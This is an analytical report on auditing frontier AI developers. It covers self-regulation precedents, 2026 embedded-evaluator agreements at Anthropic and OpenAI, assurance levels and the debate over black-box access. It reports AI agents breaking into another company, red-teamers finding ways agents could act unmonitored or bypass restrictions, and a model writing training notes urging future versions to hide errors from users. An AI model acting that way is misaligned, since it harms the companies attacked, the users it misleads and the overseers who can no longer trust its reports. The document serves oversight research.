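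This is what the theory predicts, but Lenox presents the link as speculation, and the large sample adds little support for it. Expulsion policy varies between programmes, not between companies, so a comparison of policies has only four observations, and the programmes may differ in other ways that matter.

Expulsion would also be harder to use on AI developers. An association with 160 members can lose one without much trouble, but an association of five would lose a fifth of its membership, and outsiders might stop taking it seriously. Lenox thinks Responsible Care would probably have collapsed if leading companies such as Dow and DuPont had left, so the threat of expulsion is least believable against the companies that matter most. Competition law also limits what members can do to a rival that leaves.

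The nuclear power industry is closer to AI in size. King and Lenox draw on work by Joseph Rees, who judged that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute oversaw a small number of companies that did not compete much, and it was backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice chose to show the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the regulator ordered a shutdown. AI developers are also few, but they compete fiercely, and a warning from an industry body would help only if some authority could act on it.

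Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied the role of regulators in whether industrial sites follow through on commitments to police themselves. They used data on US sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Sites were more likely to follow through when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Sites with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

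These results fit together if companies under threat make promises mainly to be left alone. They weaken the hope that voluntary commitments will reform the worst AI developers, and a pledge signed to head off a new law looks much like a promise made under threat. The finding about surveillance is harder to apply to AI, because AI auditors often have only the developer's own standards to check against, whereas clean-air inspectors have legal limits.

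### The Information Commissioner's free audits

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, ran a programme much closer to an AI audit that operators can decline. It offered to examine how particular organisations handled personal data, and counted the refusals. In 2010–11, 19% of the companies it approached accepted, against 71% of public bodies, according to Rudgard's *ICO calls for more private-sector audits*. Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Data Protection E-news* (2011) reports that the ICO approached 100 organisations in total and 30% agreed. If all three percentages describe the same group, the ICO approached about 79 companies and 21 public bodies, and about 15 of each accepted.

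The Information Commissioner, Christopher Graham, wanted companies to regard consenting to an audit as "a badge of honour", but few did. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO calls for more privacy audits* reported his complaint that many lenders and direct marketing companies were still resisting. According to the ICO's *Compulsory audit powers needed for local government* (October 2011), six of 29 banks and building societies had agreed, as had two of 19 insurers.

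The audits were free, so price cannot explain the refusals. But an audit still took up staff time, and the ICO published results and could impose penalties for serious breaches. Public bodies faced the same drawbacks and mostly agreed, perhaps partly because they had no competitors who could take advantage of a bad report.

Customers could not put much pressure on those that refused either. The ICO's announcements gave numbers for each sector but no names, so a bank's customers did not know whether their bank had declined an audit or had never been offered one.

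There was little independent evidence about whether the refusers were worse at protecting data. *Or we'll huff and we'll puff and we'll blow your house down* (2011), a post reproducing the ICO's announcement, says private companies accounted for 186 of the 603 data breaches reported to the regulator in 2010–11. But reporting was also voluntary, so companies that didn't report their breaches made the private sector look better.

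In October 2012 the ICO published the results of its first two and a half years of audits under the headline that the private sector led the way. The blogger Dissent reprinted the figures in *Private sector leads the way on data protection compliance* (2012). Eleven of the 16 companies audited had earned the highest level of assurance, compared with one of 15 health service bodies, one of 19 local authorities and two of 11 central government departments. Dissent wondered how much the results were skewed because the audits were voluntary, and later regretted repeating the headline.

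A rough calculation shows how weakly the audits supported the headline. If 19% of companies accepted throughout the period, those that accepted and scored well make up about 13% of all companies approached. The share of all approached companies that would have scored well is then between 13%, if every refuser would have scored badly, and 94%, if every refuser would have scored well. Among public bodies, 71% accepted and four of the 45 audited scored well, which gives a range of 6% to 35%. The ranges overlap, so the audits could not show which sector was better.

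If the unravelling argument holds, the companies that refused audits had worse controls than the 16 that let the ICO in. That may be true, but a bank with a cautious legal department would have sent the same refusal letter as a bank with poor controls. The audits did some good at the companies that agreed to them. Inside Privacy reports that organisations acted on more than 90% of the ICO's recommendations.

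At that time the ICO could compel audits only of central government departments. In October 2011 Graham asked for the power to be extended to local government, the health service and private companies, and cited the refusals as a reason. A year later the ICO described a request that covered only the health service and local government. It had dismal audit results from both, but none from the companies that had refused, and the companies that had accepted looked good. A company that refused an audit therefore also avoided adding to the evidence for making audits compulsory.

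The Commissioner gained this power over health service bodies in February 2015. Nearly seven years after Graham's request, the Data Protection Act 2018 extended it to almost any organisation that handles personal data, including private companies. The Commissioner can now serve an assessment notice that requires an organisation to open its premises, show documents and equipment, and make staff available for interview.

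If five AI developers accepted at the same 19% rate as the 79 companies, only about one would agree to a check. A regulator would learn almost nothing about the other four from that developer's good result, but could at least name them. The data protection regulator could already serve an assessment notice on an AI developer that handles British users' personal data. This would show whether the developer complied with data protection law, but not whether its model could help someone break into a computer network.

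## The access that frontier AI developers have granted

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give embedded evaluators access much like an employee's. By the end of November both companies had made agreements with assessors. Anthropic's terms with its main assessor come fairly close to the promise. OpenAI's terms are narrower and give the company more say over whom assessors talk to and what evidence they can publish.

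### Two pledges and an accord

In the summer of 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI (systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The first step of his plan was embedded evaluators, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that he wanted them to have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a matching pledge the same day, and OpenAI said soon afterwards that assessors should have "editorial independence".

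On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the National Law Review, the accord describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent directors should make sure the company fixes what the auditors find.

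Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency. It also doesn't specify who counts as independent, what an auditor should test or whether anyone outside the company sees the report. A signatory could comply by hiring a consultancy for two weeks and showing the result only to its board. Signatories do commit to an outside check, which the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme originally did not require. Employee-like access and freedom to publish come from the two companies' own pledges, so a developer could break its pledge without breaching the Accord.

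Agreeing terms proved difficult. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published, because they feared evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The talks also covered having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If such a bar had covered whole organisations, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, could not have made its current agreements with both companies.

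By 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible, according to one person familiar with the talks. Anthropic told Reuters that the claim that it sought significant control did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Both statements could still be true if the companies were seeking considerable control. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, and reported that developers already use such language in some contracts.

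Developers' worry about leaks has some basis. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public-facing infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

### The summer pilot at OpenAI

OpenAI had already tried deep access before either pledge. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, looked for ways round the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents for misbehaviour. They wanted to know how much of the agents' activity the system covered, and whether an agent could disable or subvert it.

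The two researchers could read OpenAI's internal code, its documentation, and the monitors' prompts and settings. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. According to a Reuters report carried by the broadcaster CNA, the two worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI staff, and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

With this access, the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to bypass security restrictions and act with its user's full permissions. Someone who could only send prompts to a public model probably wouldn't have found either.

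OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers have not verified the fixes. They examined the monitoring system only as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. The summary is therefore good evidence that the system had vulnerabilities in July, but readers can infer little from it about whether the system has any now.

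Anthropic had accepted a similar exercise earlier in the year. METR (2026) reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and wrote a 26-page report. Anthropic received the full report, and some METR staff received a redacted version. That exercise also revealed new vulnerabilities, but none severely undermined the main claims in the risk report Anthropic had published for its model Claude Opus 4.6.

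### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters reported in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* that the team has six members. They have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

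Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits to evaluators. Clubic reports that Anthropic worries architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Withholding the architecture could matter because someone judging whether a model's written reasoning would reveal a plan needs to know how much of the reasoning never appears as text, which depends partly on the architecture.

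Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag that big banks get teams of resident examiners, whereas six people with employee-level access face more internal documents than they can read. His firm sells security services and he had no inside knowledge of the project, but his point about volume is plausible. The team will have to sample, and its report will be more useful if it explains how it chose what to examine.

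Anthropic's other assessors get less. The company is setting up three tiers of access:

- In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
- The top tier adds employee-like access, and METR is so far its only member.

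SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work, so Amodei's promise of publication without editorial control does not yet apply to this tier. Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. For now, readers learn less from a favourable review by SecureBio than from one by METR, because Anthropic could have stopped an unfavourable one.

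Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially. METR seems financially secure, having reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But it depends on developers for access, and a developer that dislikes one report can refuse access for the next.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs, according to the announcement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Those resources include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (snapshots of a model saved during training).

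Apollo has published the most detailed terms. It specialises in scheming, its word for AI systems that covertly work against their developers' intentions. Six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. If all six work full time, that is about 17 times the labour of the summer pilot. They will test four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developers' control:

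- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert.
- Demanding tests do not bring subversion out.
- The models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them internally.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* had already argued for assessing the training run as well as the finished model, because tests of the final checkpoint will not be enough to judge the risk of scheming. An assessor would look at intermediate checkpoints, the tasks and rewards used in training, and how the developer responded to warning signs. OpenAI's own experience supports the idea. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had begun leaving notes during training that advised future versions to hide errors from users.

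The agreement covers much of the material Apollo asked for, including reinforcement learning records (logs of training by reward) with the available reasoning and rewards. A notice on the page of Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) summarises a later post, of 1 October, in which Apollo called for "persistent, deep access". The access in the agreement may be deep, but it isn't persistent, because it lasts four months and is restricted to agreed claims, models and periods. UA.News reports that Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

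Of the other three assessors, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. OpenAI specified the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it. The two have also agreed in principle on another test of the monitoring system, which could show whether the summer's fixes work. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps.

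Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for that work, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. The work may well make the models safer, but outsiders may learn little from it.

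The table compares the pilot, METR's work at Anthropic and Apollo's agreement. Apollo's agreement represents OpenAI's November programme because it has the fullest terms.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One from each organisation | Six | Six |
| Duration | Three weeks, from 21 July 2026 | Under way by 15 October 2026 | Four months |
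| Systems | Code, documentation, monitor prompts and settings | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, without customer data, privileged material or architecture | Material relevant to four claims, for agreed models and periods |
| Staff contact | About a dozen interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information freely | Employees approved by OpenAI |
| Publication | Broad summary of a 61-page report | METR's own assessments, with no company veto | Two reports with independent conclusions |
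| Redaction | OpenAI could redact, and the researchers could not independently reveal it | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential material, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect |

### Talking to staff

The November terms differ most from Anthropic's on conversations with employees. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. At OpenAI, Apollo may speak only to employees the company has approved, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

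Such a list spares busy engineers from constant questions and lowers the chance that someone reveals a trade secret unrelated to the audit. But it excludes the employee an auditor would most like to hear from, one who has noticed a problem and doesn't want a manager to know who reported it. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

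Apollo cannot publish a claim based only on a conversation with an employee, even an approved one. If an engineer mentions that the team switched off a monitor for part of a training run, Apollo can look for logs that independently establish this, or ask OpenAI for a written attestation, which is a formal statement confirming it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

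A requirement like this protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, such as an engineer misunderstanding what another team did. It also means that OpenAI must sometimes refuse openly instead of silently withholding information. Readers can infer more from a refusal if Apollo can specify what OpenAI refused. An insurer would learn far more from "OpenAI declined to confirm that its monitors ran throughout training" than from "OpenAI declined one attestation".

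### What redaction leaves for the reader

In the summer pilot, OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the public summary, and the two researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so. Readers therefore could not know whether anything had been removed. The researchers noted that some previous evaluations had allowed such disclosure and said they expected more transparency in future. OpenAI had told Reuters a week earlier that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions, so the pilot was an exception if that was its standard practice.

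The summary was still critical, which suggests that OpenAI did not use its right to remove everything embarrassing. But a reader cannot tell whether the summary contains the worst findings.

METR has a stronger position at Anthropic, which cannot veto its findings on risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require METR to remove information only in narrow categories, which include, according to UA.News, customer data, legally privileged material and details of architecture. METR may say publicly what kind of material was removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal the contents.

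Apollo's terms fall between these. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. UA.News reports that OpenAI can similarly withhold access to material if sharing it is technically infeasible, risks security or exposes intellectual property, but not because it would look bad. These rules are sensible, but an outsider cannot enforce them because the permitted and forbidden reasons can apply to the same material. For example, a transcript of a model trying to disable a monitor is unfavourable and also contains confidential details about the monitor, so OpenAI could cite confidentiality even if its real reason for removing the transcript was that it looked bad. Apollo could still publish its conclusion and explain that readers cannot see the evidence for it.

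An auditor's right to publish the limits of its work helps readers a lot and makes it harder for a developer to use the audit just for show. Apollo Research's reports will list the questions it could not assess, and METR has said that its report on Anthropic will describe the scope, access and other limitations of the work. Assessors sometimes go further and withhold a conclusion. *Scheming research*, Apollo's list of its assessments, includes one of Claude Opus 4.6 on which Apollo declined to give a formal assessment.

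### Whether OpenAI has kept its pledge

Several AI safety researchers think that OpenAI has not given its assessors enough access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read the staff's messages on Slack. Internal messages are one of the few places where an assessor might find a problem it did not know to ask about.

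Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, defended the depth of assessors' access, saying that they get some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use, chosen for their importance to key safety claims. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a way to obtain statements about things they learn informally.

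These are reasons to think the assessments will be useful, and Mowshowitz, one of the critics, also welcomes them and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. But these reasons do not show that the terms match the pledge. Assessors who can talk only to approved staff and cannot use Slack have less access than an ordinary employee. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, which is much less demanding, and did not mention Altman's promise. He takes this as a sign of retreat but hopes the pilot leads to something broader.

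OpenAI added to the suspicion in October when it dismissed three safety employees. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Boise State Public Radio reports that the three said afterwards they feared OpenAI was backing away from embedded evaluation. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's September statement "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

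The broadcaster's article includes OpenAI's defence of its assessment programme but no explanation of why it dismissed the three. Korbak knows more than most people about how OpenAI deals with evaluators, but he has a grievance against the company. His account is decent evidence of how the promise looked from inside the company, but it does not show that he or the others lost their jobs for helping outsiders. Still, the dismissals could make other staff more guarded. An engineer on Apollo's approved list will know that OpenAI put them there and that the last prominent contact for outside evaluators no longer works at the company.

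### The developers that have announced nothing

Of the six companies that signed the Accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have announced embedded evaluators by the end of November 2026. The other four are Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Google and Meta have given outsiders some access, since a METR report in May covered both of them along with Anthropic and OpenAI. *Landmark new METR report*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode about it, describes a tester who spent three weeks embedded at Anthropic, imagining that he was an evil version of its model Claude and trying to start a hidden deployment without getting caught. There is no sign that Google or Meta allowed anything comparable.

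The four have not necessarily refused. METR or Apollo may never have asked them, or may still be negotiating. An assessor that was refused has little reason to publicise it, since it may hope to work with the company later. A company could also have hired an auditor under a confidential contract, which the Accord permits, or agreed to testing by a government body. The explanation for Nvidia is simpler, as its main business is making chips.

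The companies that agreed are not obviously the safest either. OpenAI made its pledge after its agents had attacked another company, and ITPro reports that California sued it in the week of the November announcement, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Developers with fewer public accidents have been under less pressure to grant access. Publicity therefore probably explains some of the difference between the companies that agreed and those that didn't, and it would be unwise to rank xAI below OpenAI on safety on this basis alone.

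The silence will become more informative if it lasts. In August a developer could plausibly say that nobody knew how to give outsiders deep access without exposing its secrets. Since then, Anthropic has agreed on categories of material that stay off limits, and OpenAI has had researchers work under escort on devices that never leave the building. A developer that turns down both arrangements next year will need a better reason. Customers can also ask each of the four whether it has an external auditor, who the auditor is, and whether the auditor can publish.

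## What an auditor can miss at each level of access

Even if customers know that a developer has an outside auditor who can publish findings, they still need to know what the auditor was able to examine. Suppose a developer's public chatbot solves two of an auditor's 40 hacking exercises, but an internal version left out of the audit would have solved 25. An insurer would be wrong to conclude from this audit that the developer's models would be little help in a cyberattack. This mistake is portfolio blindness, which means judging all of a company's systems by one that appears safe.

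An auditor makes what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error when they draw a conclusion about a whole company from one part of it, or from a simplified version of it. This can happen without any dishonesty, because auditors and companies tend to pick whatever is easiest to examine, which is usually the public product.

### True findings about the wrong thing

The risk of portfolio blindness depends heavily on who chooses which systems to audit. Suppose a developer has eight systems, two of which would fail the audit. If the developer chooses one for the auditor, it can always choose one that would pass. If the auditor picks three at random from a complete list, it has a 64% chance of including at least one that would fail. That chance drops to 43% if the developer leaves one of the failing systems off the list, and to zero if it leaves off both. Testing the chosen three more carefully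 would not raise these chances.

A list of a company's models is probably most likely to omit those the company uses internally before release. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports that the risks of using these models internally fell largely outside existing external checks. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI begins to close this gap by covering how the models behaved when staff used them.

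Another abstraction error, configuration drift, happens when the system changes around an unchanged model. A model's behaviour depends on the developer's standing instructions, the filters on its inputs and outputs, the tools it can use and what it remembers about each user. Our developer might pass an audit with a chatbot that can only write text, then let it run code a month later. The developer could still truthfully claim that customers are using the audited model, but the finding about cyberattacks would no longer be much use to them.

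Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways to get around its safeguards. Findings about access controls and logging should last longer, and findings about who has authority to stop a release longer still. They cite a 2024 estimate that major models came out roughly every 110 days. At that pace, a four-month audit that began on launch day would end after the next model came out. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with a list of the conditions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them changes. The finding about our chatbot would then have lapsed on the day the chatbot became able to run code.

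A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts seems safe. A model may refuse to plan a cyberattack in one conversation, yet help with every step if an agent splits the plan into innocent-looking requests. An auditor who tests only the model could also judge the company too harshly, because a model with dangerous skills may pose little risk behind strong controls.

The fourth error is to assume that a company that protects its public service well also stores its model weights securely. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters that the auditor tested.

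### The four assurance levels

To tell readers how much an audit leaves them to take on trust, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

**AAL-1, limited assurance,** takes a few weeks to a few months and focuses on one system. The auditor runs its own tests on several versions of the model, with the safety filters on and off, reads some internal documents and interviews a few key staff. The proposal calls this black-box access, although it includes the chain of thought and output probabilities, which usually count as grey-box access.

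Such an audit can detect dangerous skills that show up in standard tests, and obvious conflicts between a company's policies and its documents. It can miss skills that only elaborate prompting brings out, staff who ignore the documents, undisclosed systems and anything the company deliberately hides. The auditor would typically report finding "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Audits at this level are feasible today, and Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples.

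AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, sets a baseline for independence, access and transparency. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the standard covers access to systems, data and documents but does not require access to the development process, the source code or the people who built the system. An evaluator could therefore read a developer's documents and meet the standard without learning whether its engineers follow them.

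An **AAL-2 (moderate assurance)** audit takes months at least and covers the company as well as its main systems. The auditor gets grey-box access, samples of training and test logs, records of important decisions, and interviews with staff from several departments. The auditor also repeats some of the company's tests and checks that customers are using the model examined in the audit. This should expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results. For example, an auditor could catch a developer that ran a test twenty times and reported only the best score, if the sampled logs included the other nineteen runs.

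An AAL-2 audit would still miss problems outside its sample, a hidden training run or a careful fraud. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of that year if companies and auditors invested in it. The autumn agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI come close to AAL-2 in depth, but Apollo's covers four claims, not the whole company.

**AAL-3, high assurance,** is a multi-year commitment. The auditor has white-box access to every model, can examine any system or decision, and routinely sees internal messages about safety. Someone other than the company pays. The auditor should also be able to detect a large undisclosed training run by accounting for the company's computing power. Most concealment would fail, though a company could still succeed by tampering with the monitoring equipment or colluding with others. Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 infeasible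 in January 2026 but thought it possible in early 2027 with heavy investment. Even METR's current access at Anthropic falls short of AAL-3, because it excludes the models' architecture.

**AAL-4, very high assurance,** assumes that a well-funded company will cheat whenever it can. Several independently chosen teams would monitor the company continuously and inspect its buildings at short notice. They would use hardware that can prove what it ran, destroy sample chips to look for tampering, and offer rewards to staff who report hidden computing power. The intended uses include checking an agreement between the United States and China. A completely new method of cheating could still go undetected. This level is infeasible today, and the proposal's most optimistic date for achieving it is late 2027.

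The lists of what audits can detect at each level are expert expectations. Nobody has measured how often an AAL-2 audit catches a cherry-picked result, and accountants' poor record at catching fraud is a reason to be cautious about the higher levels. Several contributors also work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo, which would benefit from deeper access. Still, the scale helps readers interpret a report. An insurer that sees "limited assurance" knows not to be reassured if the report mentions no problems in the rest of the company.

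### The dispute over black-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only query a model cannot rule out failures. One harmful answer proves that the model can fail, but however many harmless answers auditors get, an untested prompt could still produce a harmful one. If 3,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no failure, an auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 such prompts would. On a service that handles 100 million prompts a day, that still allows for about 100,000 failures daily. The estimate also doesn't apply to attackers, who don't choose their prompts at random.

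An auditor with the weights can calculate how small changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful answer, and use this to guide the search for prompts that produce one. Attackers already do this on models whose weights are public, then try the resulting prompts on private ones. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found this way. An auditor who can only converse with the model would probably miss such prompts, because they often look like gibberish.

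The auditor can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, to see what a thief could do with stolen weights. A small number of harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety training. Black-box tests of the finished product cannot show this risk.

Looking inside a model might provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who worries that a model flatters users by echoing their politics. If a classifier cannot tell from the model's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to match the user's politics. This is stronger evidence than a set of neutral answers, but the classifier may have missed information that is there. Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are still imperfect.

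Cen and Alur defend black-box access as the minimum for any meaningful audit and a workable balance between scrutiny and secrecy. They argue mainly that other evidence is less conclusive about the system in use. The same training data and methods can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness, so an auditor can't tell from these alone how a particular model behaves, but can find out by querying it. Auditors can also use the same test on different companies' models, and keep using it when a developer changes its model's architecture. Black-box access is cheaper, too, and exposes fewer secrets.

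Black-box tests reveal nothing about a developer's intentions or working practices. For example, around 2017, Facebook's system for ranking posts gave emotional reactions five times the weight of likes, which unintentionally promoted emotional content. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the weighting could have asked about it much earlier.

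The two sides therefore disagree less than the papers' titles and summaries suggest. Both think some audits need more than queries. Cen and Alur think full access to the development process is often unnecessary, while Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever an audit has to be rigorous. Cen and Alur are more convincing on hiring tools, where the law concerns the rates at which different groups are selected. Casper and colleagues have the better case when the claim is that a language model cannot help anyone break into a network, because one rare failure could disprove it.

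Cen and Alur also show why the auditor's presumption before testing matters. Suppose a standard allows harmful answers to at most 1% of prompts, and the operator permits 100 test prompts. If all 100 answers are harmless, an auditor who presumes that the system complies has no grounds to fail it. But a system that gives harmful answers to exactly 1% of prompts would still give 100 harmless answers in a row 37% of the time. An auditor who presumes non-compliance would need 299 harmless answers in a row to bring that chance below 5%. An operator with something to hide therefore gains by limiting the test when the auditor presumes compliance. Presuming non-compliance removes that advantage, because the operator has to allow more prompts to pass.

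Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets an auditor run any analysis on the model remotely but not copy its weights. This weakens the secrecy objection to deep access. Such access is hard to design because an auditor could reconstruct the weights from some combinations of results, so the paper suggests a procedure for developers to challenge individual requests. Auditors could instead work on site, as nuclear inspectors already do.

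Some investigators do not get even the minimum access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven pre-agreed questions, but they could not query the main model involved.

### Trading access for data and computing power

If an operator refuses to open its model, an auditor might ask for more queries instead. Goyal and colleagues tested how well this works by training small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job. They varied three resources: access (the number of the target model's internal layers the probe could see), data (the number of queries or transcripts), and compute (the size of the probe). Where two combinations gave equally good audits, one resource could replace another.

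One task was to measure a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

The targets were 1,650 small classifiers. With reasonably large probes, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access by only 0.01 to 0.03. Access added little because the gap between the two groups' approval rates depends on the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor can already see. The auditor has to estimate both rates from a limited sample, and seeing the internal layers does not enlarge that sample. If both rates are near one half and the queries are split evenly between the groups, a simple count has a typical error of 0.5 with four queries and 0.1 with 100.

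Access mattered far more when the probe had to detect a developer that answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored this task by the chance that the probe would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Probes with access only to the model's final prediction stayed at about 0.5, however much data and compute they had. Access to the model's raw score and internal layers raised the average to about 0.69, which extra queries could not do, but the probes still made many errors.

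The last task was to detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to internal layers again mattered most, and on average more data only partly made up for not having it. A probe trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to any internal layers scored 0.90, while one trained on only 100 transcripts with access to a single layer scored 0.92. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98, and further layers added almost nothing. Mistral's model was the only one for which more data could make up for the missing layers.

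These scores came from the kind of lie the probes were trained on, where the model was instructed to deceive. On other kinds of lie, the average score for probes with the most data and access fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, where a model changes its answer under pressure, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie. An auditor worried about lies that nobody asked for should therefore not rely on the high scores.

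The study is a good guide to which resource to ask for, but its estimates of how many queries can replace internal access won't carry over to a real audit. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs, and the study did not vary access to weights, training data, logs or staff. The researchers also trained their probes using known correct answers, which an auditor of a secretive company would not have. An operator's offer of more queries in place of internal access is fair if the auditor is measuring a fairness gap, but poor if the auditor doubts that the answers are genuine.

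### Honest, careless and deceptive operators

How much a good result proves also depends on the operator. The table shows which claims an audit can support at each level of access, assuming the model does not recognise that it is being tested.

| Access | Honest, competent operator | Careless operator | Deceptive operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and a few documents (AAL-1) | How the tested version behaves on similar inputs | Failures the auditor saw | Failures the auditor saw |
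| Grey-box access, sampled logs, interviews (AAL-2) | Whether the company followed its own rules for the systems examined | The same, but only in the areas sampled | Failures and contradictions the auditor found |
| White-box access and freedom to look anywhere (AAL-3) | The risk from the company as a whole | The same, including systems that managers had overlooked | Most claims, if the monitoring is sound |
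| Continuous independent verification (AAL-4) | Little more than AAL-3 | Little more than AAL-3 | That no forbidden activity took place, unless the company used an unknown method |

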